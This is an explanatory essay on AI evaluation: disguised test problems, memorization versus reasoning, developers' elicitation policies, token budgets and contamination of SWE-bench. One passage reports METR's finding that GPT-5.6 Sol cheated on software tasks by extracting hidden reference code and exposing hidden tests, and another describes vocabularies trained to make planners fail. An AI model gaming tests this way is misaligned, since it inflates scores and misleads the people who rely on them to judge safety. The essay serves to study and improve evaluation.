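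Team members with olympiad experience then reviewed the disguised problems, and two medallists from the international competition confirmed that a sample could still be solved by the same steps. The team also ran a randomized trial in which 172 people each received either the original or the disguised version of one of six easier problems. People scored 5.7% lower on the disguised versions, probably because of the unfamiliar spelling.

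On a scale where 1 means every answer was exactly right, the best models' scores fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the disguised ones. On the six problems from the human trial, the average over all models fell from 0.45 to 0.37, but reasoning models dropped only 5.8%, about as much as people. The unfamiliar spelling alone could explain the reasoning models' drop on those six problems, without any loss of memories. Six easy problems are too few to show that the same holds for the full set.

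To separate the possible causes, Khouja and colleagues also tested five problems from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online, and found a similar drop. The models could not have memorized those answers, so the disguise probably kept them from using what they had learned about the languages. The drops were especially large for some widely spoken languages, including Japanese, Finnish and Italian, which a model is likely to have learned well.

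To test the effect of tokenization, the researchers gave a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, the same puzzles with dashes between the letters or with every letter as a separate token. The score on the disguised problems fell from 0.050 to 0.045 with dashes and 0.035 with separate letters, whereas it should have risen if bad tokenization were the main obstacle. The dashes lowered the score more on the original problems, from 0.087 to 0.051, almost as low as on the disguised ones. So familiar fragments may have helped the model recognize real words. But all these scores are so low that the experiment is weak evidence either way.

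Khouja and colleagues treat knowledge of a language as a shortcut, which is reasonable in a test of reasoning. A test of translation would be meant to measure that knowledge, so a disguise that removed it would make the result useless. Whether a lower score on the disguised version reveals a fault in the original score therefore depends on what the test was meant to measure.

### The case that remains for retrieval

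Those who suspect that models retrieve remembered solutions can point to a case in which scores collapsed even though the new names made sense. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) disguised two famous logic puzzles, the Zebra puzzle and the Einstein puzzle, whose solutions are widely available online. Each puzzle gives a list of clues about five neighbours that determines who owns which pet, who drinks what and so on. They kept the logic and replaced the items with other ordinary words, for example turning yellow into azure, or drinks into hobbies.

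On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the grid almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced every item with another of the same kind, such as one colour with another, both models did little better than the 20% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 held up better, though its score also fell as the changes became more extensive. Lost memories are a much more plausible explanation than lost meaning, since "azure" is as good a colour as "yellow". Ordinary replacement words also should not cause much trouble with tokenization or load.

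This result is compatible with Stein and colleagues' result, even though both experiments included GPT-4o. The Einstein puzzle is a single problem with a published solution that a model can memorize. A program for Ferry has to solve many different tasks, so memorizing the answer to one is not enough. Re-theming can therefore reveal retrieval in one test and little sign of it in another.

The retrieval camp also has an answer to the experiments in which meaning mattered. The domain file for Ferry states every rule whether or not the names are helpful, yet GPT-4o went from solving all the tasks with helpful names to solving 1% without them. Stein and colleagues themselves say that the models can reason about strategies "as long as the domains have a connection to real world semantics". That ability is narrower than a score of 100% on the original Ferry suggests. Someone who wants a planner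 for any domain, as the organizers of the 1998 competition did, has good reason to count the drop against the model, even if it never memorized an answer.

Performance can also vary between disguises of the same kind. When Khouja and colleagues counted only a model's worst result across the spellings of each problem, the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.29 instead of 0.48. All the disguised versions are equally unfamiliar and follow the same logic, so memorizing some of them cannot explain the variation. It suggests that the model's reasoning is unreliable in a way that an average score does not show.

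## The view that risk depends on what a model can do, by whatever means

To measure how reliably a model reasons, an evaluator can look at its worst result across several spellings of a puzzle, as Khouja and colleagues did. An evaluator measuring how dangerous the model is should look at its best result, because a criminal can try several wordings and keep the answer that works. The criminal will also use the real names of software or microbes.

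Evaluators who start from threats argue that it doesn't matter how a model succeeds. If a model can guide a novice through making a known poison, the harm is the same whether the model remembered the method or worked it out.

On this view, disguising test problems can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that solves at least 70 of 100 tasks in a biology test, and a model solves 80 when the tasks use the usual names but only 50 when they use new ones. If the developer relies on the second score, it will release the model to the public without the safeguards.

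Risk therefore depends on the highest performance a determined user could obtain. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the user can keep trying. A model that breaks into a system in 10% of independent attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. For this reason OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), advises evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

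### Looking for the most that an attacker could get

Many developers have written this aim into their safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, said they intended to draw out a model's full capabilities. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, developers should likewise "minimise the risk of under-elicitation".

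Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to approximate everything that the attacker they have in mind could get out of the model. They use its most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), testers may also train it further, since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI still regards the result as a "lower bound", because somebody may later find a better way to use the model.

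Google similarly argues in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its evaluations need to be conservative, because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it. But Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so in that case it can also check whether its own research is getting faster.

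Some policies add a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and in the version that took effect in July 2026 it promises regular risk reports and "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are dangerous.

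The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls avoiding underestimates of what models can do "a key priority" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

AISI has also measured how much capability an evaluation can miss when the token budget is small. In *More compute, more capability*, it reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. A larger simulated attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

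Token budgets have a particularly large effect on estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest ones first. But a bigger budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

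A disguise could make this kind of underestimate worse. The disguised version of a task may take more reasoning than the original, as the disguised planning problems did for o1-preview, so a cap that is generous for the original may be too low for the disguised version.

### Knowledge that carries over to real targets

The threat-based view depends on a distinction between recalling a technique and recalling an answer. Suppose a CTF uses a website that passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database. A model that knows about this class of flaw, SQL injection, can type in a database command and read the flag. It could do the same to any real website with that flaw. A model that has memorized the flag can submit it and get the same score, but the flag is useless anywhere else.

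An evaluator should ask whether the material a model recalls would help against the real targets that the test represents, however specific that material is. A model may remember a working attack on one published flaw in a program, for example. That is a single stored answer, but it works on every computer that runs the program without the fix. The same question applies to material that an agent finds during the test. Searching the web is a normal part of solving a CTF, so a success should count if the agent used an explanation of the flaw, but not if it used a walkthrough of that challenge.

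Recall should also count only to the extent that it adds to what an attacker could do anyway. OpenAI's baseline is a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. According to the policy that METR quotes, Microsoft gives its lowest risk rating for weapons of mass destruction to models that only repeat public information. A model helps a novice much more if it picks out the right public information and explains what to do when an experiment fails.

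How much recall matters also depends on which threshold an evaluator is testing. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers helping novices create *known* threats, which a model might do largely from memory. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, and no training text contains the full method for that. Anthropic draws a similar line between non-novel and novel weapons. For AI research, OpenAI's High threshold is a model as useful to each researcher as a capable mid-career engineer, and such an engineer uses many known methods.

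| Risk | Recall that should count | Recall that should not count | A threshold that recall alone cannot reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | How a class of flaw works; a known attack on software still in use | The flag or walkthrough of a test challenge | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
| Biological | Published laboratory methods and how to fix common mistakes | The test's answer key | Developing a dangerous new agent |
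| AI research | Known training methods and common bugs | A task's hidden tests or reference solution | Replacing a company's entire research staff |

The last column shows a limit to the claim that how a model succeeds doesn't matter. When a threshold concerns new attacks or discoveries, evaluators need to know whether the model worked out its answer or recalled it, because a model that only recalls can't give an attacker anything new.

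OpenAI faced this problem when it tested its model Astra for cyber risk. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

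Stored answers were less likely to help Astra on the newer test, but it could still use everything it knew about browsers and their usual weaknesses. Randomly renaming the code might have hidden both the stored answers and this general knowledge. New problems that keep their real names work better for an evaluator who wants to remove only the recall that would not help a real attacker.

### The costs of rating a model too low or too high

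A rating that is too low can have very serious consequences, since OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer that has published the weights can't take them back when it discovers the mistake.

A rating that is too high also has drawbacks, as the case of Astra illustrates. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later with stronger protections.

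OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It also limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers at first, and warned that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, these delays, limits and interruptions would have added little safety. Restrictions on defenders could even have reduced safety by leaving some flaws unfixed for longer.

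Google recommends less demanding protection for the weights of a model that can greatly assist cyberattacks than for one that can fully automate AI research. In the cyber case, it expects that defenders could adapt if someone stole the model, so the benefit of stricter security probably wouldn't justify the harm to innovation.

A simple calculation shows how the two errors should affect a decision. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss if a developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and *C* the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards work, and their cost is negligible compared with the harm they prevent, the developer should use them when

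*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the developer should act when the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. So the case for safeguards can be strong even when the model is probably harmless.

But the calculation needs an honest estimate of *p*. The asymmetry is a reason to act on weak evidence of danger, but not to inflate it. If evaluators count memorized flags as hacking to be on the safe side, developers cannot tell which models need the safeguards most. People may also stop taking warnings seriously after several false ones. METR had this balance in mind in 2024 when it proposed a test protocol meant to avoid being "overly conservative".

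### How inflated scores mislead

People use scores to forecast progress, compare models, and decide whether a model is safe to release. For these purposes, an overestimate can be as harmful as an underestimate. METR (2026) found an extreme case when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

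METR estimates the time horizon at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The result depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

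METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The news site Transformer reported in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that, by the first count, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. By the last count, it would have looked like a very large advance. AISI has estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks double every 4.7 months. At that pace, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take almost two years, so a forecaster who chose the wrong count could be badly wrong about when a dangerous ability will arrive.

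Breaking into a test's grading system takes some skill, and an evaluator concerned with cyber risk should record it, but it is poor evidence that the model can do 270 hours' worth of software development. Underestimates distort forecasts too. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons on its cyber tasks was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget than with the smaller one.

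Memorized answers can also make a safeguard that is worse at preventing hacking look better. Suppose a model without safeguards gets 80 flags in 100 challenges, 50 by hacking and 30 from memory. With safeguard A, which blocks most hacking but no memorized flags, it gets 5 by hacking and 30 from memory, for a score of 35. With safeguard B, which blocks the memorized flags but less of the hacking, it gets 30, all by hacking. B seems safer because its score is lower, but the model gets six times as many flags by hacking as it does with A.

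In its playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators to choose a test based on the claim they want to support. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, they should use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably assemble. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, they should match the resources of the attacker it is meant to stop, because too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a failure would be.

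## Do disguised domains still defeat current models?

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 could barely plan when a domain's names were disguised, and o1-preview lost about half of its successes. In a more recent test, the strongest model lost only 6% of its successes, but other capable models lost a quarter or more. Researchers can also still find names that make a good planner fail at easy tasks.

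### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran the most informative of the recent tests, reported in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which extends an earlier research note, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Depending on the domain, a solver stacks blocks (Blocksworld), makes sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), paints floor tiles (Floortile), runs a lift (Miconic), steers planetary rovers (Rovers), pushes boxes around a grid (Sokoban), collects spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner) or delivers packages (Transport).

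The researchers generated 45 new tasks per domain, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. The tasks follow the competition's settings for size, and many are far larger than PlanBench's problems. Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with up to five in PlanBench, and the longest plan found by LAMA, a classical planner, has 1,438 steps.

Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the domain and task files, a checklist of common mistakes, and worked examples from two other domains. VAL checked every plan. The researchers disguised the tasks by random renaming and ran three classical planners for comparison.

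| System | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names | Successes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Under the usual names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner. Under random names it solved three fewer, still a large improvement on GPT-4, which had solved none of the 600 much smaller problems in that kind of disguise. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did no better than GPT-4.

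A high score on tasks with the usual names is a poor guide to how well a model does on disguised ones. GPT-5 solved 50 more ordinary tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but only six more disguised ones. A small overall loss can also hide large changes in individual domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 23 solved tasks to 9 in Miconic and from 38 to 25 in Childsnack, but it gained nine tasks in Spanner and seven in Blocksworld. Chance probably accounts for some of these changes, since each task had only one attempt.

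### Recognizing Blocksworld without its names

Random names hide the words in a domain but not its structure. Blocksworld has four actions. Pick-up and put-down each involve one block, while stack and unstack each involve two. Pick-up and put-down undo each other, as do stack and unstack, and all four change whether the hand is empty, a fact that involves no block. A model trained on text about many planning domains could identify Blocksworld from this pattern.

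Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently did. In its reasoning traces (the working it produces before an answer), Corrêa and colleagues saw it recognize the disguised versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It never recognized the other four domains. If recognition is what protects a model from a disguise, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have lost fewer tasks in the domains it recognized. Adding up the results by domain gives these totals, out of 180 tasks in each group:

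| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 → 65 | 97 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of seven tasks in each group, which suggests that recognizing the domain helped it little. It solved 134 disguised tasks in domains it never identified, which is some of the best evidence so far that a language model can plan from the stated rules.

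The other models make the comparison harder to interpret. Without the names, GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes in the first group, the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized, and 17% in the second. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. If the first group depends more on names in general, recognition may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro a lot. At GPT-5's rates, it would have lost about 43 tasks in the first group and 25 in the second. Even then, something other than recognition must explain why it lost only seven in the second.

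There are other reasons for doubt. The researchers reported recognition only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so GPT-5 may have recognized the same domains and failed anyway. A net loss of seven tasks could mean seven losses and no gains, or twenty losses and thirteen gains. Gemini may also have detected resemblances that don't appear in its available traces. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's public interface provides only summaries of Gemini's traces. A more direct experiment would add a sentence naming the original domain to half of the disguised prompts.

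### Names chosen to make a model fail

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, came close to that experiment while looking for the most harmful names. They trained a small language model to invent new vocabularies, rewarding it whenever a DeepSeek model failed to plan with its names and giving it a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. A conventional solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution.

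The researchers tested these names on an updated DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025. Besides Blocksworld, they used simple tasks in a grid of rooms, such as Unlock, in which an agent picks up a key and opens a door. These are the success rates for a single attempt:

| Task and model | Usual names | Random English words | Names trained to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
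| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |

DeepSeek-R1 did much worse with the second disguise than with the first. Both disguises remove all the original names, so the loss of those names cannot explain the extra drop, which reflects how much the new names mislead the model. An evaluator trying to estimate how much a model relies on retrieval would therefore get very different answers depending on which disguise they chose.

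Many of the failures were also easy to fix. When a verifier pointed out errors and DeepSeek-R1 had three rounds to produce a plan, its success rate on Blocksworld with the most misleading names rose from 33% to 76%. GPT-4 had gained little from much more of this feedback.

The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each strange name probably meant, mainly in a grid task where an agent has to reach a particular object. The model recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies with which it usually failed to plan. When the researchers rewrote the problems using its translations, it planned well. The results for Blocksworld and for o4-mini were similar, though the models found the original meanings somewhat harder to recover.

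So recognizing a disguised domain can help a lot if the model then plans in familiar words. GPT-4 had done poorly even with a dictionary, but it had to translate, plan and translate back in a single answer. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that models may struggle to interpret a vocabulary and plan with it at the same time. This could also explain why a model might recognize a domain in its reasoning but benefit little, since it still has to track the strange names and use them in its plan.

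### Success at a higher price

A capable model may solve a disguised problem but need more work to do it. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the tasks it solved under random names than on those it solved under the usual names. Their comparison leaves out failed tasks, so it may understate the increase. Part of the increase may come from the names themselves, because a long random string breaks into more tokens than a short English word, and a model that works through a plan has to write the names repeatedly.

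The same pattern appears outside planning. In *ALBI* (2026), GPT-5.4 Pro and versions of Claude and Gemini had to find logical rules that fit a set of examples by proposing a rule and revising it after each test. All three solved every task with or without meaningful names, so success rates alone would have shown no effect. But without meaningful names, GPT-5.4 Pro needed 1.36 times as many rounds, Gemini 1.53 times and Claude 1.67 times.

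If tokens are limited, the extra work can make a model fail. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and that its failures often came near the upper end of its token use. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, the longest plan that LAMA found for Blocksworld had 1,194 steps. At 47 tokens per step, a plan of that length would take about 56,000 tokens. That fits within the 65,536 available to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a disguise that increased the tokens used per step by 17% would push it over the limit.

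Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its token limit, so running out of tokens may partly explain its loss of 14 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues used each provider's default limit. To tell whether a model needed more tokens or couldn't solve the task, an evaluator could count the runs that reach the limit and repeat them with a higher one.

A tight token limit may also have contributed to Qwen 2.5-72B's drop in performance when Debnath and colleagues renamed Blocksworld by degrees. They allowed the model only 2,048 tokens per answer. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 14,000 tokens on ordinary Blocksworld and about 31,000 with the most misleading names. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen isn't the same kind of model and its problems were short.

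A larger token budget will not fix every failure, because it does not help a model that stops early with a wrong plan. On the task of reaching an object, the most misleading names reduced DeepSeek-R1's average output from 13,900 tokens to about 10,600. The model also used words that often signal self-correction, such as "wait", only about a third as much.

### Other tests of recent models

Bohnet and colleagues went beyond renaming and rewrote Blocksworld as a problem about a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by arrows. The table became a root node, and the hand became a "transfer node" that could hold one other node. Instead of `unstack c a`, the model had to write `DETACH_NODE(c, a)`. The new version has the same moves but no blocks, towers or gravity.

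In ordinary Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro solved problems that required retrieving more than 100 blocks from different towers and stacking them. In the graph version, it began to fail occasionally at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. The researchers think the unfamiliar presentation may be partly responsible. Graphs are a standard topic in computer science, so the rewriting is closer to a change of theme than to random renaming. The result is still good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's success did not depend on the words of Blocksworld.

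Two smaller tests had similar results. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to work out the state of a game several moves ahead from its formal rules, and disguising the rules lowered their scores only mildly. The type of disguise mattered, perhaps because placeholders such as `term1` and `term2` are easy to mix up. *INDUCTION* (2026) includes a pilot test with 30 logic problems. After the predicates were renamed, Gemini 3 went from 12 correct answers to 10, while GPT-5.2 went from 20 to 22. But the original predicates had names like P and Q, so renaming them removed hardly any meaning.

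*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), however, reports that nonsense names severely hurt performance on 100 Blocksworld problems when models planned directly. When the same kind of model only had to write the formal problem for a classical planner, the names made little difference. The researchers see the first result as a sign of some memorization. The second suggests that the models could read the renamed rules and had trouble only with finding a plan.

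There appear to be no published tests of disguised planning domains on models released since mid-2026. Even Obadinma and Zhu's November 2026 paper used models well over a year old. The improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that newer models may lose even less when a domain is disguised, but a trend within one company's models is a weak basis for predicting how other companies' models will do.

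### A disguise that everyone has seen

In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues described progress on PlanBench as "surprisingly slow", but some models now solve almost all of its disguised problems. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested several in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), which they later updated with 2026 models. Gemini-3-flash, working alone, scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld. It scored 97.5% on Logistics with misleading names and 96.8% on ordinary Logistics, so the disguise made no visible difference.

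GPT-5.4 did far worse, with 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld and 7.3% on the disguised Logistics. But it also scored only 49.3% on ordinary Logistics, which is surprising for a successor to GPT-5. The way the researchers ran or graded the test may partly explain the low scores. They had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a reference plan instead of checking it with a validator. When they graded the same answers three times, the score varied by 6 percentage points on Mystery Blocksworld and by 10 on ordinary Logistics. Such a grader may also reject a valid plan that differs from the reference.

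Gemini-3-flash's scores have a different problem. PlanBench's misleading names have been public since 2022, so a model may have read in training that `attack` means `pick-up` and `feast` means `unstack`. It could then translate the names, and the disguised problem would be little harder than ordinary Blocksworld, even if the model hadn't memorized any plans.

A model could learn this from plenty of available material. A Stanford website now offers data from Valmeekam and colleagues' PlanBench experiments on 11,076 test items, including the prompts, the models' answers and whether each plan was valid. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) also used a similar set of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. None of this shows that Google trained Gemini on such material, but it makes a near-perfect score hard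 to interpret.

Testing models with a fresh set of names would help settle the matter. If a model does much better with the published disguise than with a new one of the same kind, it has probably learned the published names. La Malfa and colleagues did not make this comparison. New names are easy to generate, and even the large test by Corrêa and colleagues cost only about $100 for GPT-5. Because Corrêa and colleagues also used new tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 successes out of 360 are better evidence of planning ability than Gemini-3-flash's 97%.

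### What renaming can still show

GPT-4 failed on almost every disguised problem, but some models now succeed, so evaluators have to interpret successes as well as failures. If the names and tasks are new, a score that doesn't drop when the problems are disguised is strong evidence that the model didn't depend on familiar words. It doesn't show that the model would do as well in an unfamiliar domain, because the model may have recognized the structure and applied a method it had learned for the original domain. Renaming can't rule this out because it leaves the structure unchanged, so an evaluator who wants to remove that advantage has to change the rules.

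If a model had enough tokens for both versions, a large drop still shows that it depends on names, as DeepSeek-R1 did. But the size of the drop doesn't measure retrieval, because it varies with the names the evaluator picks. A model that has memorized nothing could still fail many more tasks because the new names mislead it.

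## How much do agents' scores owe to answers already seen?

Renaming gives only indirect evidence of retrieval. Researchers can also look for it directly, by getting a model to recite a test's answers or by reading an agent's logs to see whether it looked them up. They have caught many models both ways. But a model may have seen the answer to a problem that it would have solved anyway, so catching it doesn't show how many points the answer was worth. The amount by which seen answers inflate a score is

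*e* × (*a* − *b*),

where *e* is the share of tasks whose answers the model has seen, *a* is its success rate on those tasks, and *b* is the success rate it would have had on the same tasks without the answers. Take a model that has seen the answers to 20% of the tasks and solves all of those. If it could have solved 90% of them unaided, its score is 2 points too high. If it could have solved none, its score is 20 points too high.

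Most studies of contamination estimate *e*, but *b* is harder to estimate. When an agent looks answers up, an evaluator can block the source and rerun the tasks. The evaluator can't block a model's memory in the same way.

### Reciting the fixes in SWE-bench Verified

The best-known case is SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 that tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is based on an issue, such as a bug report, that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

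The issues, the code and the developers' fixes are public, so a model may have trained on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for this. For every problem, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the problem's ID, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details of the problem from the other model. It could reword its prompts, change the other model's standing instructions or write the opening words of that model's reply.

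After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the problem had come out, from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced details of some problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a login function in Django, a toolkit for building websites, when given the problem's ID and part of a sentence. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another Django problem and its fix, including line numbers, when given only an ID. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word.

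The Claude example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers' fix only deleted those lines, so any agent taking the test could read them in the code it received. The other two examples include code that didn't exist until the developers made the repair. But the models may have learned that code from later versions of Django, which all include the fixes, rather than from SWE-bench. An AI developer that carefully removed the benchmark from its training data could therefore still train a model on the answers.

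OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that a parameter of that name might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

If all 31 of GPT-5.2's successes came from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The effect of memory could be smaller if some were lucky guesses, or larger if memory also helped with ordinary problems. OpenAI concluded that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but it did not estimate how much more likely.

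### Tests that reject correct work

The same audit found errors in the opposite direction. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests for a Pylint problem import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
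| The tests check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The developers of SymPy fixed three faults at once; the description covers one, but the tests cover all three |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Such flaws are probably less common among the problems OpenAI didn't audit, because it audited only those that o3 had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of trouble.

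Both errors can affect the same problem. The test for `edit_only` was unfair to anyone who didn't already know the name, and GPT-5.2 apparently passed because it knew the name. If a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones, and passes those 31 only from memory, its score is 80%. An evaluator who corrects only for memory counts those 31 as failures and gets 73.8%. An evaluator who drops all 82 flawed problems gets 369 successes out of 418, or 88.3%. Correcting only one error can therefore leave a score further from the truth than correcting neither.

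OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks. When it tested whether models had memorized that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete fix. But in July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Many of the tests were again too strict. Others were too lenient. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

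### Remembering a fix or working it out

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to count how many SWE-bench Verified problems models remember. Human experts divided each problem's description into pieces and revealed them to a model one by one, from general to specific, without showing it any code. After each round, they checked whether the model had correctly stated something that was not yet in the prompt. Every model they tested did so on more than 65% of the problems, and gave concrete details of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

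The 65% figure probably overstates memory, because it includes problems where the model only named the right file or function. Anyone who knows Django well can often guess where a fault lies. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could name the faulty file from the text of an issue. According to the summary in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench problems and up to 53% for problems from elsewhere. So models can often find the right file through good guesses and general familiarity. These may also explain part of the gap between the two rates, since SWE-bench draws on popular projects whose code a model has probably seen many times.

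The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memory, though some short fixes are obvious. Many programmers would handle a missing username with the same two lines. Running the procedure on new problems would show how often a model appears to recall a fix it can't have seen.

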